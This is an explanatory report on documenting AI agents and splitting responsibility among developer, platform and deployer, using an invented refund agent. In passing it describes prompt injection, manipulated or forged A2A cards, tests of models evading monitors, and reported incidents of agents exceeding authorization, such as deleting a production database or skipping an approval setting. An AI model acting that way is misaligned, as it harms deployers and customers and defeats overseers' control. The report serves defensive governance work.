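# Documenting AI agents and dividing responsibility between developer, platform and deployer

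## What an AI agent is made of and which companies supply the parts

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps, through tools and with limited human involvement. When a customer asks about a refund, a chatbot explains the shop's policy, while an agent looks up the order, checks it against the policy and sends the money back. Businesses already use agents to file expense claims, close help-desk tickets and answer customers. Usually one company trains the model, another sells the product that turns the model into an agent, and a third deploys the agent. Each company knows its own part better than the other parts, which makes an agent harder to document than a model.

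There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead describes features that agents commonly share. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, toward a goal that a user sets. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, distinguishes agents from assistants in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). An agent uses the information it finds in a loop of planning and acting, so the ability to search, which many assistants have, is not enough to make a system an agent.

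*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the best source for a test of whether a product is an agent. It surveys 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To be included, a system had to be able to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer as well as read them, and choose its own tools. It also had to be versatile, which would exclude an agent that only handles refunds. This definition is narrower than ordinary usage, though the index does include the products companies use to build such single-purpose agents.

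### The parts

IMDA lists eight components of an agent. The model, in most current agents a large language model, interprets requests and produces the next step. Instructions are plain-language text that sets the agent's role and limits, usually in a system prompt, which the model receives before anything the user types. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions, either in the text the model is currently processing or in an outside database. Planning is the model's ability to set out a series of steps for a task. Tools are software the agent uses to act, such as a database query or a payment function, and protocols standardize how the agent communicates with them. Controls (access rights, automatic filters, human approvals) restrain the agent, and logging records what it does. DRCF uses the engineering term "scaffolding" for the software that coordinates a model's inputs and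 outputs.

Without tools, the model can only produce text. As Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, the model lists the steps and the person carries them out, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. With tools, the scaffolding shows the model which functions are available, and the model outputs a request for one of them. The software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then produces another request or a final answer.

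The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives those requests a common format. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' announcement of the July 2026 version, shows a sample message. It contains the method ("tools/call"), the name of the tool ("search"), the input (a query for "otters") and the name and version of the application that sent it. It has no field for the reason for the call. A tool that needs confirmation returns a reply marked "input_required", and the application sends the original call again with the user's answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this so that its tools check with the user before running a query that would delete data. An approval point, a step at which the agent must wait for a person's consent, can therefore be inside a tool that neither the model's developer nor the agent's builder wrote.

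MCP is now widely used. Its maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits, and Staufer and colleagues found support for it in 20 of their 30 agents. A second protocol, Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), lets agents communicate with each other. Only six of the 30 supported it, all of them platforms for businesses. Connected agents can conflict. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks the larger refunds.

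### Action space and autonomy

Two agents with the same list of parts can still differ in what they can do and in how much of it they do unasked. IMDA distinguishes between the two. The action space is the set of actions an agent is able and permitted to take. It depends mainly on the agent's tools and access rights, which determine whether it can reach only a sealed test environment, the company's internal systems or outside services, and whether it can only read data or also change it. A computer-use agent, which clicks and types on a screen as a person would, may have only one listed tool, yet its action space includes nearly everything a logged-in employee could do.

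The other dimension is autonomy, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has a tiny action space and high autonomy, while an agent with dozens of tools that asks before each step has a large action space and low autonomy. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the level of autonomy as a design decision. In their example, the same model, with the same tools on the same computer, is asked at each of five levels to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

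| Level | User's role | How the research request goes | Example system, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarizes on demand | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent split the plan between them; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over | OpenAI Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, asking the user for preferences and expertise; the user can request changes but not take over | Gemini Deep Research |
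| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for blockers and sign-offs, such as a login | Devin, a coding agent |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read the logs or switch it off | The AI Scientist, a research system |

L3 and L4 are the easiest levels to confuse. An L3 agent asks what kind of report the user wants, whereas an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance as they rise, which is a sensible default. But the step from L4 to L5 may matter less than it seems, because how carefully people approve an agent's actions matters as much as its level. Feng and colleagues point out that if one easy approval is all that separates an L4 agent from a risky result, its risk is close to that of an L5 agent.

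A product rarely has a single level of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues found that people designing an agent on a business platform work with the software at L1 or L2, and that the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change.

A level is also hard to interpret without knowing which scale it comes from. DRCF's scale has five levels too, but their names describe the software. Its "operator" is an agent that completes a bounded task once a person authorizes it, while Feng's operator is a person who directs everything. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes a scale whose top level is a system able to perform all tasks without oversight or control, and it reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Staufer and colleagues place several products at L5 on Feng's scale. Both can be right, because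 Feng's L5 requires only that the user has no part in the task at hand.

### The companies and people involved

Three roles matter most. The model developer trains the underlying model. The platform provider sells a product that turns the model into an agent by adding instructions, tools, memory and controls, or that lets customers do so. The deployer uses the agent for its own purposes. (In EU law, "provider" is a separate term that can apply to any of the three.) The other roles are the tool supplier, whose software connects the agent to an outside system; the user, who by Feng's definition is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another agent; and the outsider, who never dealt with the agent but is affected by its action.

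In the first version of its framework, from January 2026, IMDA put platforms and finished agents under one heading. In the May version, it separated out the "system provider", the firm that builds the agent, and noted that a company that develops and deploys an agent holds both roles.

One company often fills more than one of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the software around it and can see how people use it. Dayos, a Singapore company, sells a platform for business agents and handles its internal IT requests with an agent built on it, so it is both platform provider and deployer. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, is closer to the typical case. Its Breeze product runs on OpenAI's models, which HubSpot's customers cannot inspect. Those customers make agents by filling in templates, and HubSpot cannot foresee every use. Staufer and colleagues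 call the resulting agent "a joint product of the platform and the business user" and add that neither side fully controls or sees what the other contributed.

### An invented example: the refund agent

A hypothetical retailer that wants to automate refunds configures an agent on a platform company's agent builder. The builder runs on a third company's model, and the agent connects to the retailer's payment system, which a payment company operates. Customers write to the agent in a chat window. It pays small refunds by itself and holds larger ones until an employee approves them.

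| Part | In the invented refund agent | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A general-purpose language model | Model developer |
| Instructions | A standard system prompt plus the refund policy | Platform provider; retailer |
| Memory | The stored conversation; the customer's order history | Platform provider; retailer |
| Planning | The model's ability to set out steps, inside a loop that the platform runs | Model developer; platform provider |
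| Tools | Order lookup, which only reads; a refund function, which moves money | Retailer; payment company |
| Protocol | An MCP connection between the agent and the payment system | Platform provider and payment company, each at its own end |
| Controls | Access rights, the refund limit, the employee's approval | Platform provider builds the settings; retailer chooses them |
| Activity log | Stored inputs, tool calls, actions and approvals | Platform provider; payment company for its own transactions |

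Of the four companies in the right-hand column, only the retailer has a direct relationship with the customer. The retailer is the deployer, and it also helped build the agent by configuring it.

Feng's scale assumes that the person who makes the request also approves it, but in the invented case the customer asks and an employee approves. The agent runs at L4 when judged by the employee's involvement, which is the part the retailer can design. The outsider might be a cardholder who never opened the chat window but whose refund goes astray because somebody else typed in her order number. Even a customer who did open it may struggle to challenge a refused refund, which DRCF names as a decision that people could find difficult to contest.

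### Why a description of the model does not describe the agent

Suppose a second invented retailer uses the same model but gives its agent only the order lookup. That agent can give a wrong answer or reveal somebody's order. The refund agent can do both and can also pay the wrong person, which is harder to undo. If either retailer lets its agent read web pages or email from strangers, an attacker can plant instructions in that text (prompt injection). An agent instructed to follow a fixed procedure is also more predictable than one instructed to use its judgment. IMDA lists all of these as factors that raise or lower risk, and all of them can change while the model and its documentation stay the same. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that may become invalid if the agent gains a tool that can alter a database or moves to a new environment, in which case the developer would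 have to apply for renewal.

Documentation of AI systems first developed around data and models. Datasheets (2018) describe a dataset, including its purpose and how it was collected; model cards (2019) describe a trained model, its intended uses and its measured performance. Neither format has an obvious place for a refund limit or the name of the employee who may raise it, and cards for individual agents came later. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators who rely on model-only documents risk "false assurance", because behavior that matters for safety comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. Model documents are still necessary because nearly all of the 30 agents in the index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A weakness in one family can therefore affect many agents at once, and a retailer that rents the model through a platform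 would struggle to discover it alone.

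## Documents that describe an agent

Several documents could describe the refund agent of the retailer in the invented example. The model developer publishes a system card, a report on the tests, risks and safeguards of a model or product. The retailer can write its own agent card for people to read, giving the agent's owner, tools and purpose. If other companies' agents need to contact the refund agent, the retailer also needs a small file in the format of Google's A2A protocol. That file is also called an agent card, which causes confusion because it has no entry for much of what a reader would expect to find in the human-readable card.

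### System cards

OpenAI has written system cards for whole products as well as for models. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) opens with the product's parts, which include a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connectors to outside sources such as Google Drive. For OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* lists safety training against harmful tasks and prompt injection as model-level safeguards, and configurable network access and a sandbox (a sealed environment in which the agent runs) as product-level safeguards.

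A company that rents a model gets the effects of the model's training but not the developer's sandbox. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) covers training and sandboxing in separate chapters. When Codex runs in the cloud, OpenAI hosts it in an isolated container with network access off by default. When it runs on a user's own machine, the sandboxing method is different. Neither sandbox would protect the hypothetical refund agent, which runs on another company's platform and needs a live connection to a payment system.

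Some results in a product's card are of little use for judging the product. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), which covers the coding agent, reports that the model avoids disallowed content in conversation about as well as GPT-5.2-Thinking does, but adds that OpenAI does not intend the model for conversation. A reader who wants to know what Codex might do to a company's files has to look elsewhere in the card.

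OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains many more tests of agents, although Astra is a model, not a finished product. Some chapters cover the model alone: its training data, its answers to harmful or health-related questions, its false statements, and its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). Others test the model while it uses tools. OpenAI checks whether it resists prompt injection, respects warnings, deceives users when its search tool is broken, or engages with messages from outside agents when it should not. The company also puts the model into realistic work environments and simulates its own internal Codex traffic to forecast misbehavior.

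In its summary of the results, OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found Astra significantly less likely to make unauthorized transactions, lose data or take excessive access. A retailer would worry about these failures, but cannot work out from a comparison with an older model how often they still happen.

According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI monitors agents in live use with a system that inspects their reasoning and actions for signs that they are exceeding the user's instructions, and that can pause or end the activity. The Astra card has a long chapter on how well monitoring works, including tests of whether the model can control its written reasoning or evade a monitor. OpenAI takes the trend in these results seriously and concludes that it needs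 auditing methods beyond reading the model's reasoning.

OpenAI and its outside evaluators ran all these tests in their own settings, without the platform provider's tools or the retailer's refund policy. The retailer can learn from the card about a type of failure worth testing for, but not whether the refund agent pays the wrong person. The card also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) less than eleven weeks after the Astra card, and if a platform provider switches models, its customers are left with a card that describes the old one.

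Product pages fill part of the gap. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the controls on the company's always-on agents. Each agent has its own computer and works in the apps that the user connects. Users can set custom rules, and a separate check takes place before the agent acts. A buyer would need to read such a page for the controls alongside the system card, which describes how the model behaved in tests.

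### Human-readable agent cards

The organization that runs an agent has to document what only it knows. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) studied what practitioners would want in such a document. They interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and other experts at companies expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance decisions.

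The card's fields come from the interviews. In the survey, 80.2% of the executives rated automatic blocking of agents that violate policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% rated audit trails the same way. Both authors work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They thank the company's experts for informing the findings and do not explain how they chose the interviewees. The study is good evidence of what worries some practitioners, but ten interviews are too few to show what companies in general want.

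Much of the worry was about agents that nobody tracks. Employees without technical training can now build agents with simple tools, and some companies have thousands of them. An agent often runs with its creator's access rights. One interviewee in healthcare gave the example of an employee who is allowed to see patient records and shares an agent they built with a colleague who isn't. The colleague can then get the records through the agent.

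Interviewees wanted an agent card that would work like a nutrition label. The entries below are invented.

| Field practitioners asked for | Entry for the invented refund agent |
|---|---|
| Owner or deployer | The retailer; its head of customer service |
| Developer | The platform provider, with settings by the retailer |
| Connected tools and agents | Order lookup, which only reads; refund function, which moves money |
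| Inputs and outputs | Customer messages and order records; replies and refund requests |
| Abilities and expected behavior | Pays small refunds; holds larger ones for an employee |
| Autonomy level | L4: works alone, stops for sign-offs |
| Risk assessment | Main risk: a refund to the wrong person |
| Evidence of least privilege | Export of the access settings; record of a blocked attempt to change an order |

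Least privilege means that an agent has only the access its task requires. This field is the most demanding because practitioners asked for evidence. An export of the settings lets a second person check the agent's access, which the words "minimal access" on a card do not. For the autonomy level, Elsayed and Jones suggest three values (task-level, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous), while the invented card uses the five levels of Feng and colleagues.

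The US Department of Energy's *Agent Card Template* similarly treats the human-readable card as the "basic unit of documentation" for an agent. The department warns that its completed examples may not be current or approved for new use, and tells readers to check the version before copying anything. The warning calls the document a "model card", which suggests that the template developed from that older format.

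One independent developer's draft template, listed in a software directory as Ecosyste.ms' *Agent Cards*, is designed for software as well as people to read. It covers an agent's tools, what it refuses to do, what it remembers and how it has been evaluated. The practitioners' list omits refusals and memory. Both matter for the invented refund agent, because a customer may ask it to refund somebody else's order and it has access to order histories. The practitioners' fields are more useful for finding out who is responsible for an agent and how much damage it could do, so a deployer would do well to combine both sets of fields.

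Any card filled in by hand goes out of date when somebody connects a new tool. Elsayed and Jones propose that governance software generate the card from the platform's own data and add fresh test results as they arrive. Their employer would have an interest in this proposal, but it is sensible for the list of tools and access rights. It would work less well for the agent's purpose or the reason it needs a particular tool, which a person has to supply.

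A card also covers only one agent. Interviewees wanted an inventory of all a company's agents ("You have to start with a catalog", one said) and a map of the connections between them, because a third party's agent may pass a task to tools that the company never approved.

### The A2A agent card

Google released A2A in April 2025 so that agents from different organizations could find and use each other. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how it works. A user gives a task to a coordinating agent, which downloads the A2A cards of possible helpers, usually from a standard location on each helper's website. The text of the cards goes into the coordinating agent's model along with its other input. The model then selects a helper and sends it the task, without anyone needing to read the cards.

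Version 1.0 of the A2A card has 14 fields. The eight required ones are the agent's name, description, version, network interfaces, capabilities, default input formats, default output formats and skills. Optional fields include the organization behind the agent, sign-in methods and signatures. The "capabilities" field is misleadingly named, since it covers features of the connection, such as whether the agent can stream its reply. The "skills" field describes what the agent does for a user. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept" for behaviors at which the agent is likely to succeed.

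Suppose the invented retailer lets shoppers' own AI assistants contact its refund agent. Its A2A card, also invented and with the web address left out, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Refund Agent",
  "description": "Handles refund requests for online orders.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "(the agent's web address)",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
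      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "partnerKey": {
      "apiKeySecurityScheme": { "location": "header", "name": "X-API-Key" }
    }
  },
  "securityRequirements": [ { "schemes": { "partnerKey": {} } } ],
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "request-refund",
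      "name": "Request a refund",
      "description": "Checks an order and refunds eligible purchases.",
      "tags": ["refunds", "orders"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The retailer uses this card to advertise one skill and one way to sign in. The key controls who may contact the agent, not what the agent may do in the payment system. The card omits the refund limit, the employee's approval, the tools and the model. A second invented retailer whose agent pays refunds of any size could publish the same text. If the first retailer deleted the skill from the card, its agent would still have access to the refund function.

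The *Agent contract specification* from Storyteq, a marketing-software company, covers version 0.3 of the format. It warns developers to expect no fields for tools, permissions or the choice of model, because a separate key governs tool access on Storyteq's platform. Version 1.0 has no such fields either. The omission is deliberate, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work. A company can attach further information through an extension, but a permission listed there would still only be a description. The payment system's access settings determine what the refund agent can do, whatever its card contains.

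### What a signature proves

An A2A card specifies where other agents should send work, so a forged one is dangerous. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for users of the AG2 agent software, explains that a person who substitutes a false card can redirect requests to another computer or remove the sign-in requirement. The defense is a digital signature, but AG2 makes signing optional for publishers and checking optional for recipients.

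*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the signing procedure. The publisher's software rewrites the card in a standard form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, and computes a signature from the result using a private key that only the publisher should hold. The recipient puts the received card into the same form, obtains the matching public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered an entry since the card was signed.

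A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of a particular key published the card and that nobody has changed it since. To know which company holds the key, the recipient must already have a reliable link between the two. An impostor could publish a card in the retailer's name, sign it with their own key and pass the mathematical check. Ghumare advises recipients to verify the signature first, then decide separately whether to give work to the organization behind the key.

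Even a card from a known company may be false. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that a correctly signed card can exaggerate an agent's skills or contain text meant to steer the model that processes it. They sort these manipulations into ten types with three broad aims: to get an agent chosen over its rivals, to misrepresent what it does, or to hide either of these from automatic checks. A publisher might claim an accuracy figure without evidence, or list several harmless-looking skills that become harmful in combination.

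The researchers probed 36.1 million internet domains for A2A cards and found 310 public ones. They then planted manipulations in copies of real cards and tested a checker that combines fixed rules with a language model's judgment. With the best model, the checker caught 97.0% of the manipulated cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. On a second set of invented cards, the share caught ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine models, so a company that installs such a checker needs to know which model it uses.

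The checker examines the text of the card before anyone uses the agent. It can catch a weather assistant that offers cryptocurrency transactions, because that skill does not fit the stated purpose. It has much less evidence to work with when a refund agent often gets refunds wrong but its card describes them in plain, plausible language. Somebody has to test the agent to find those errors.

### How to state a limitation

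A useful statement of an agent's limitations describes a tested failure, the test conditions and how often the failure occurred. A buyer learns nothing from "The agent may make mistakes", which is true of every agent. OpenAI's June 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 comes closer to being useful. The security vendor NeuralTrust reports that the Sol model scored 1.000 for robustness to prompt injection through connectors but 0.910 through function calls. The invented refund agent moves money through a function call, so a builder using that model would know to test function calls first.

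Citing the card, NeuralTrust also reports that Sol takes actions users did not authorize, including deleting infrastructure, more often than GPT-5.5 does. This is more informative than a disclaimer because it identifies the failure and whether it has become more or less common. But without knowing how often this happens, a deployer cannot judge whether an occasional human check is enough.

For the refund agent, an invented entry in the retailer's human-readable card might read:

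> Version 1.0 of the agent requested a refund larger than the purchase in six (3%) of 200 test chats, each with instructions hidden in the customer's message. The payment system's limit blocked four of the six. All the chats were in English.

The retailer now knows that two excessive refunds got past the limit, so it might lower the limit or have an employee approve any refund that exceeds the purchase price. It also knows that it has no evidence about chats in other languages.

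With six failures in 200 chats, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Even zero failures would leave some doubt, since an agent that fails 1.5% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 200 independent tests. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of producing an excessive request, 50 attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one.

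The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI cautions that the error rates in its content tests do not represent average use. Similarly, every chat in the invented refund tests contained an attack, so the 3% is not the share of ordinary refunds that go wrong. To estimate that share, the retailer would need a second test on a sample of normal requests. It would have to repeat both tests if the model or tools changed, because the results apply only to version 1.0.

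## Documents that say what an agent may do

Suppose the refund function in the invented example accepts any amount up to the price of the order. The agent can then refund €900 for a sofa. The retailer should decide whether to allow this, since it is the retailer's money. System cards and human-readable agent cards describe how a model or an agent behaves, not what the retailer allows it to do.

Only the deployer knows enough to answer it. The model developer has probably never heard of the retailer. The platform provider can see which tools the retailer has connected, but not how much a new customer service employee may refund without asking, or which kinds of refund have attracted fraud. Even the retailer cannot set one rule for every use of the agent. It might let the agent pay €100 for returned goods and nothing for complaints about late delivery.

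*Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (Duet, 2026) describes a real agent that could act without clear limits. The startup Andon Labs put the agent, called Mona, in charge of a small café in Stockholm, where it ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed. Duet, who works on AI at the World Economic Forum, blames unclear boundaries and weak oversight as well as the technology. A spending limit would have capped the waste, but it would not have made Mona order the right ingredients.

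### The World Economic Forum's profile

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, proposes a form called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). The profile is a type of authorization record, in which the deployer states what one agent may do in one workflow, who approved it and who supervises it. An agent needs a separate profile for each workflow, but several agents that work together as one system share a profile.

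| Section | What it records | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's task, what lies outside it, the named owner | Deployer |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, types of data, countries | Deployer, with IT and data staff |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Which actions are permitted, conditional or prohibited; who approves those with serious effects | Deployment owner, with risk and compliance staff |
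| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical control behind each limit | Engineers |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests required for release; evidence needed before the agent gets wider powers | Deployer, with developers and subject experts |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Live monitoring, past incidents, every material change | IT and operations staff, later the agent's manager |
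| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | Approvals, review dates, events that require a new approval | Governance and risk staff |

The developer contributes the agent card, including known limitations, supported tools and safety assumptions. The deployer adds the agent's role, its limits and the events that need a checkpoint. Two named people must then approve the draft: the deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results, and the risk owner, who accepts the risk of letting it act.

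Section D is the most useful part because the team has to name a technical control for every limit in Section C, which reveals any limit that has none. The Forum adds that no critical limit should depend solely on one AI system overseeing another.

A team fills in the profile over three phases, each with a gate at the end. During system design and assessment, it completes Sections A to C, designs the controls and tests for D and E, and arranges who will sign G. The deployment owner and the risk owner must approve the draft before the team moves on. During prepare and deploy, engineers build the controls, test the agent in a sandbox and start monitoring. They also check that they can pause the agent, withdraw its access and reverse its work. Before the agent goes live, it must meet the test thresholds for its level of risk, and the required people must have signed. The last phase, monitor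 and improve, continues while the agent is in use, so the team repeats its gate at every scheduled review. When the deployer retires the agent, the record should show that somebody revoked its access and who took over its tasks.

Besides scheduled reviews, the team has to re-authorize the agent after an incident, when its behavior drifts, or when its scope, context, tools, authority or level of risk changes. For a new model or a rewritten prompt, the Forum has the team assess the change and seek approval only if it affects what the agent may do in practice. A retailer could reasonably conclude that a model update doesn't change the refund limits and skip the approval, even though the test results in Section E would no longer apply.

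The Forum also requires a profile for agents that employees build for themselves, once those agents connect to company systems, spread across teams or take actions with serious effects. This rule would cover many of the untracked agents that worried the practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed, provided that somebody notices when an agent meets one of these conditions.

The profile is still a proposal. The Forum calls it an "early contribution" to standards and drew on workshops and interviews with practitioners, but presents no deployment that used it. Duet names no organization that has adopted it either. The Forum lists faster deployment at lower risk among the benefits, but without such examples this is unproven. A small company may also find seven sections and half a dozen roles a lot of work, although the Forum lets organizations match the level of detail to the risk.

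### A record for the refund agent

A short version for the refund agent might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Section | Entry for the invented refund agent |
|---|---|
| A. Scope | Version 1.0. Refunds for online orders; no exchanges and no goodwill payments. Owner: head of customer service |
| B. Context | Chat on the retailer's website; order database and payment system; customers' names and order histories |
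| C. Authority | **Allowed:** refunds up to and including €100. **With an employee's approval:** above €100, up to and including €500. **Prohibited:** above €500; any change to an order |
| D. Controls | The platform holds refunds above €100 until an employee approves. The payment system rejects refunds above €500. Access to orders is read-only |
| E. Evidence | Test chats with hidden instructions, and a sample of ordinary requests |
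| F. Monitoring | Activity log of requests, tool calls, refunds and approvals |
| G. Sign-off | Head of customer service and head of risk. Review every six months, and after an incident or a change of model, tools or limits |

The exact wording of limits matters. If the record allowed refunds "up to €100" and required approval "from €100", a refund of exactly €100 would fall under both rules.

The record has no daily total, which becomes important once something goes wrong. Teams can easily leave it out, because filling in Section C one action at a time gives them no obvious reason to add up the actions. The Forum does suggest spending caps, but mainly to limit the agent's own running costs, such as repeated use of the model.

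### When one agent calls another

When one agent gives work to another, the Forum limits the second agent to the permissions that both hold. If both have a limit on an amount, the lower limit applies.

Suppose the invented retailer adds a complaints agent that may award up to €500 and can call the refund agent. The refund agent still cannot pay more than €100 on its own, because the lower of the two limits applies. A €300 refund needs an employee's approval, whoever requests it. If the complaints agent could pass its higher limit to the refund agent, anyone who manipulated the complaints agent could get around that approval. If the complaints agent's limit were instead €50, the refund agent could pay only €50 on its behalf, even though a customer who asked the refund agent directly could receive €100.

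To apply the rule, the software has to determine who is calling and what the caller may do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why this is difficult. When a coordinating agent hands a task to a helper, the instruction appears where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks fully authorized even if no user asked for it. Anthropic's software therefore checks the task before the helper receives it and reviews the helper's actions before the results go back.

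The rule fits poorly when agents come from different companies. A shopper's AI assistant has no authority over the retailer's money, so on a strict reading the intersection of the two agents' permissions is empty, and the refund agent could never issue a refund through the assistant. It makes more sense to treat the assistant as a customer making a request, and to apply the intersection rule only where one agent passes on its owner's authority. The Forum acknowledges that buyers' and sellers' agents may have conflicting limits, but offers no general method for resolving them.

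### Policy Cards

The Forum's profile is mainly for people to read, although the Forum expects it to develop into a format that software can enforce. Mavračić (2025) had proposed such a format seven months earlier in *Policy Cards*. A Policy Card is a JSON file (structured text that software can process) with ten sections on topics such as the card's scope, its rules, monitoring and change management.

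Each rule consists of an actor, an action, the thing acted on, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation to a person. The middle band of the refund agent's record could become this invented rule:

```json
{
  "id": "AR-REFUND-ESCALATE",
  "subject": "agent",
  "action": "issue_refund",
  "resource": "refund",
  "condition": "amount > 100 AND amount <= 500",
  "effect": "require_escalation",
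  "evidence_required": ["order_id", "amount", "approver_id"]
}
```

The last line lists the data that the system must record whenever the rule applies. In Mavračić's example of a bank's payments agent, this data includes the result of the customer's identity check, a risk score and a reference number for any escalation. The bank keeps these records for 90 days and reviews its risk detectors and escalations every 14 days.

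A card can also contain exceptions, each with an approver, a reason and an expiry. Mavračić's card for a medical triage assistant has one for remote clinics that lasts 12 hours and needs two people's approval. The invented retailer might use an exception to raise the €100 limit to €200 during the weekend of a product recall. The limit would return to €100 automatically when the exception expired.

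The payments example also shows how hard it is to write complete rules. The agent may pay a known payee up to 2,000 if the identity, risk, device and sanctions checks are all satisfactory. It must escalate a payment if, for instance, the risk score is 0.70 or higher, or if a first payment to a payee is at least 1,000. It must refuse if the customer has failed the identity check or the payee is under sanctions. A payment of 5,000 to a known payee with clean checks meets none of these conditions. Mavračić prints only a selection of the rules, so another one may cover it, but any card needs a default for cases its rules don't cover.

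A card also needs an order of priority for its rules, because a payment can be both high-risk and subject to sanctions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built permission software that applies the strictest matching rule and asks the user if no rule matches.

Mavračić validated the format and some example cards. A program checks that a card has all its sections, does not expire before it takes effect and has matching evidence fields across sections. The bank's card and the triage card pass. Mavračić also states that two agents built on the same model will behave differently if they have different cards, but reports no experiment in which a card changed what an agent did. Mavračić leaves it to future work to translate the rules into languages that existing enforcement software can run, so a card can pass every check and have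 no effect on the agent.

### Requested and enforced rules

Mavračić suggests that the agent could read and obey its card, and that separate software could also check each action against the card. The separate check is a much stronger safeguard. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for a company putting a rule in the prompt and relying on the model to comply. Baracaldo describes an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. If the agent's access rights had not included deletion, the database would have rejected the command.

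The refund agent may not follow the instruction "never refund more than €500" in its system prompt, but a payment system that rejects larger refunds enforces the limit. The retailer can use both, since a model given the limit can explain it to the customer instead of trying a payment that fails.

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested the difference with six models. In one scenario, a user got ordinary support, then asked the agent to delete some user accounts, saying that a manager had approved it verbally. When the agent had every tool available and no hard limit, it left the accounts alone and refused or escalated the request in 35 of 60 trials (58.3%). When it couldn't reach the administrator's tools, it did so in all 60. The researchers also set a $500 refund limit in a simulated authorization layer,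 and no refund above that amount went through. They work for Skilder, which makes this kind of access control, and a limit written into code should hold almost by definition. The 58.3% is more informative because it shows how unreliable the models were without such a limit.

A limit on the amount cannot stop the agent from paying €90 to the wrong person or skipping an identity check. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) addresses such missed steps in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. An agent based on GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four attempts on 42% of tasks. This rose to 62% when a second model tracked each request through the company's procedure and told the agent what to do next. The improvement is large, but the second model can make mistakes too, and the agent still failed at least once on more than a third of the tasks.

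Software can enforce more than the simple limits in a written policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes translating airline and retail customer-service rules into formal logic, which a program checks before the agent acts. With 32 agents running at once, the typical check took less than a millisecond. The retail rules depend on the state of the order, which the program can look up. Some airline rules depend on the customer's reason for canceling, which the program has to extract from the conversation. Strictly enforcing those rules has limited value because the customer may be lying.

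A product setting may also do less than its label suggests. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval". Claude still created an email draft without asking, apparently because an automated reviewer had inferred the user's consent from the prompt. The invented retailer should therefore use a test refund to confirm that its platform holds payments above €100, and repeat the test when it checks whether the record is still true.

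### How well approval points work

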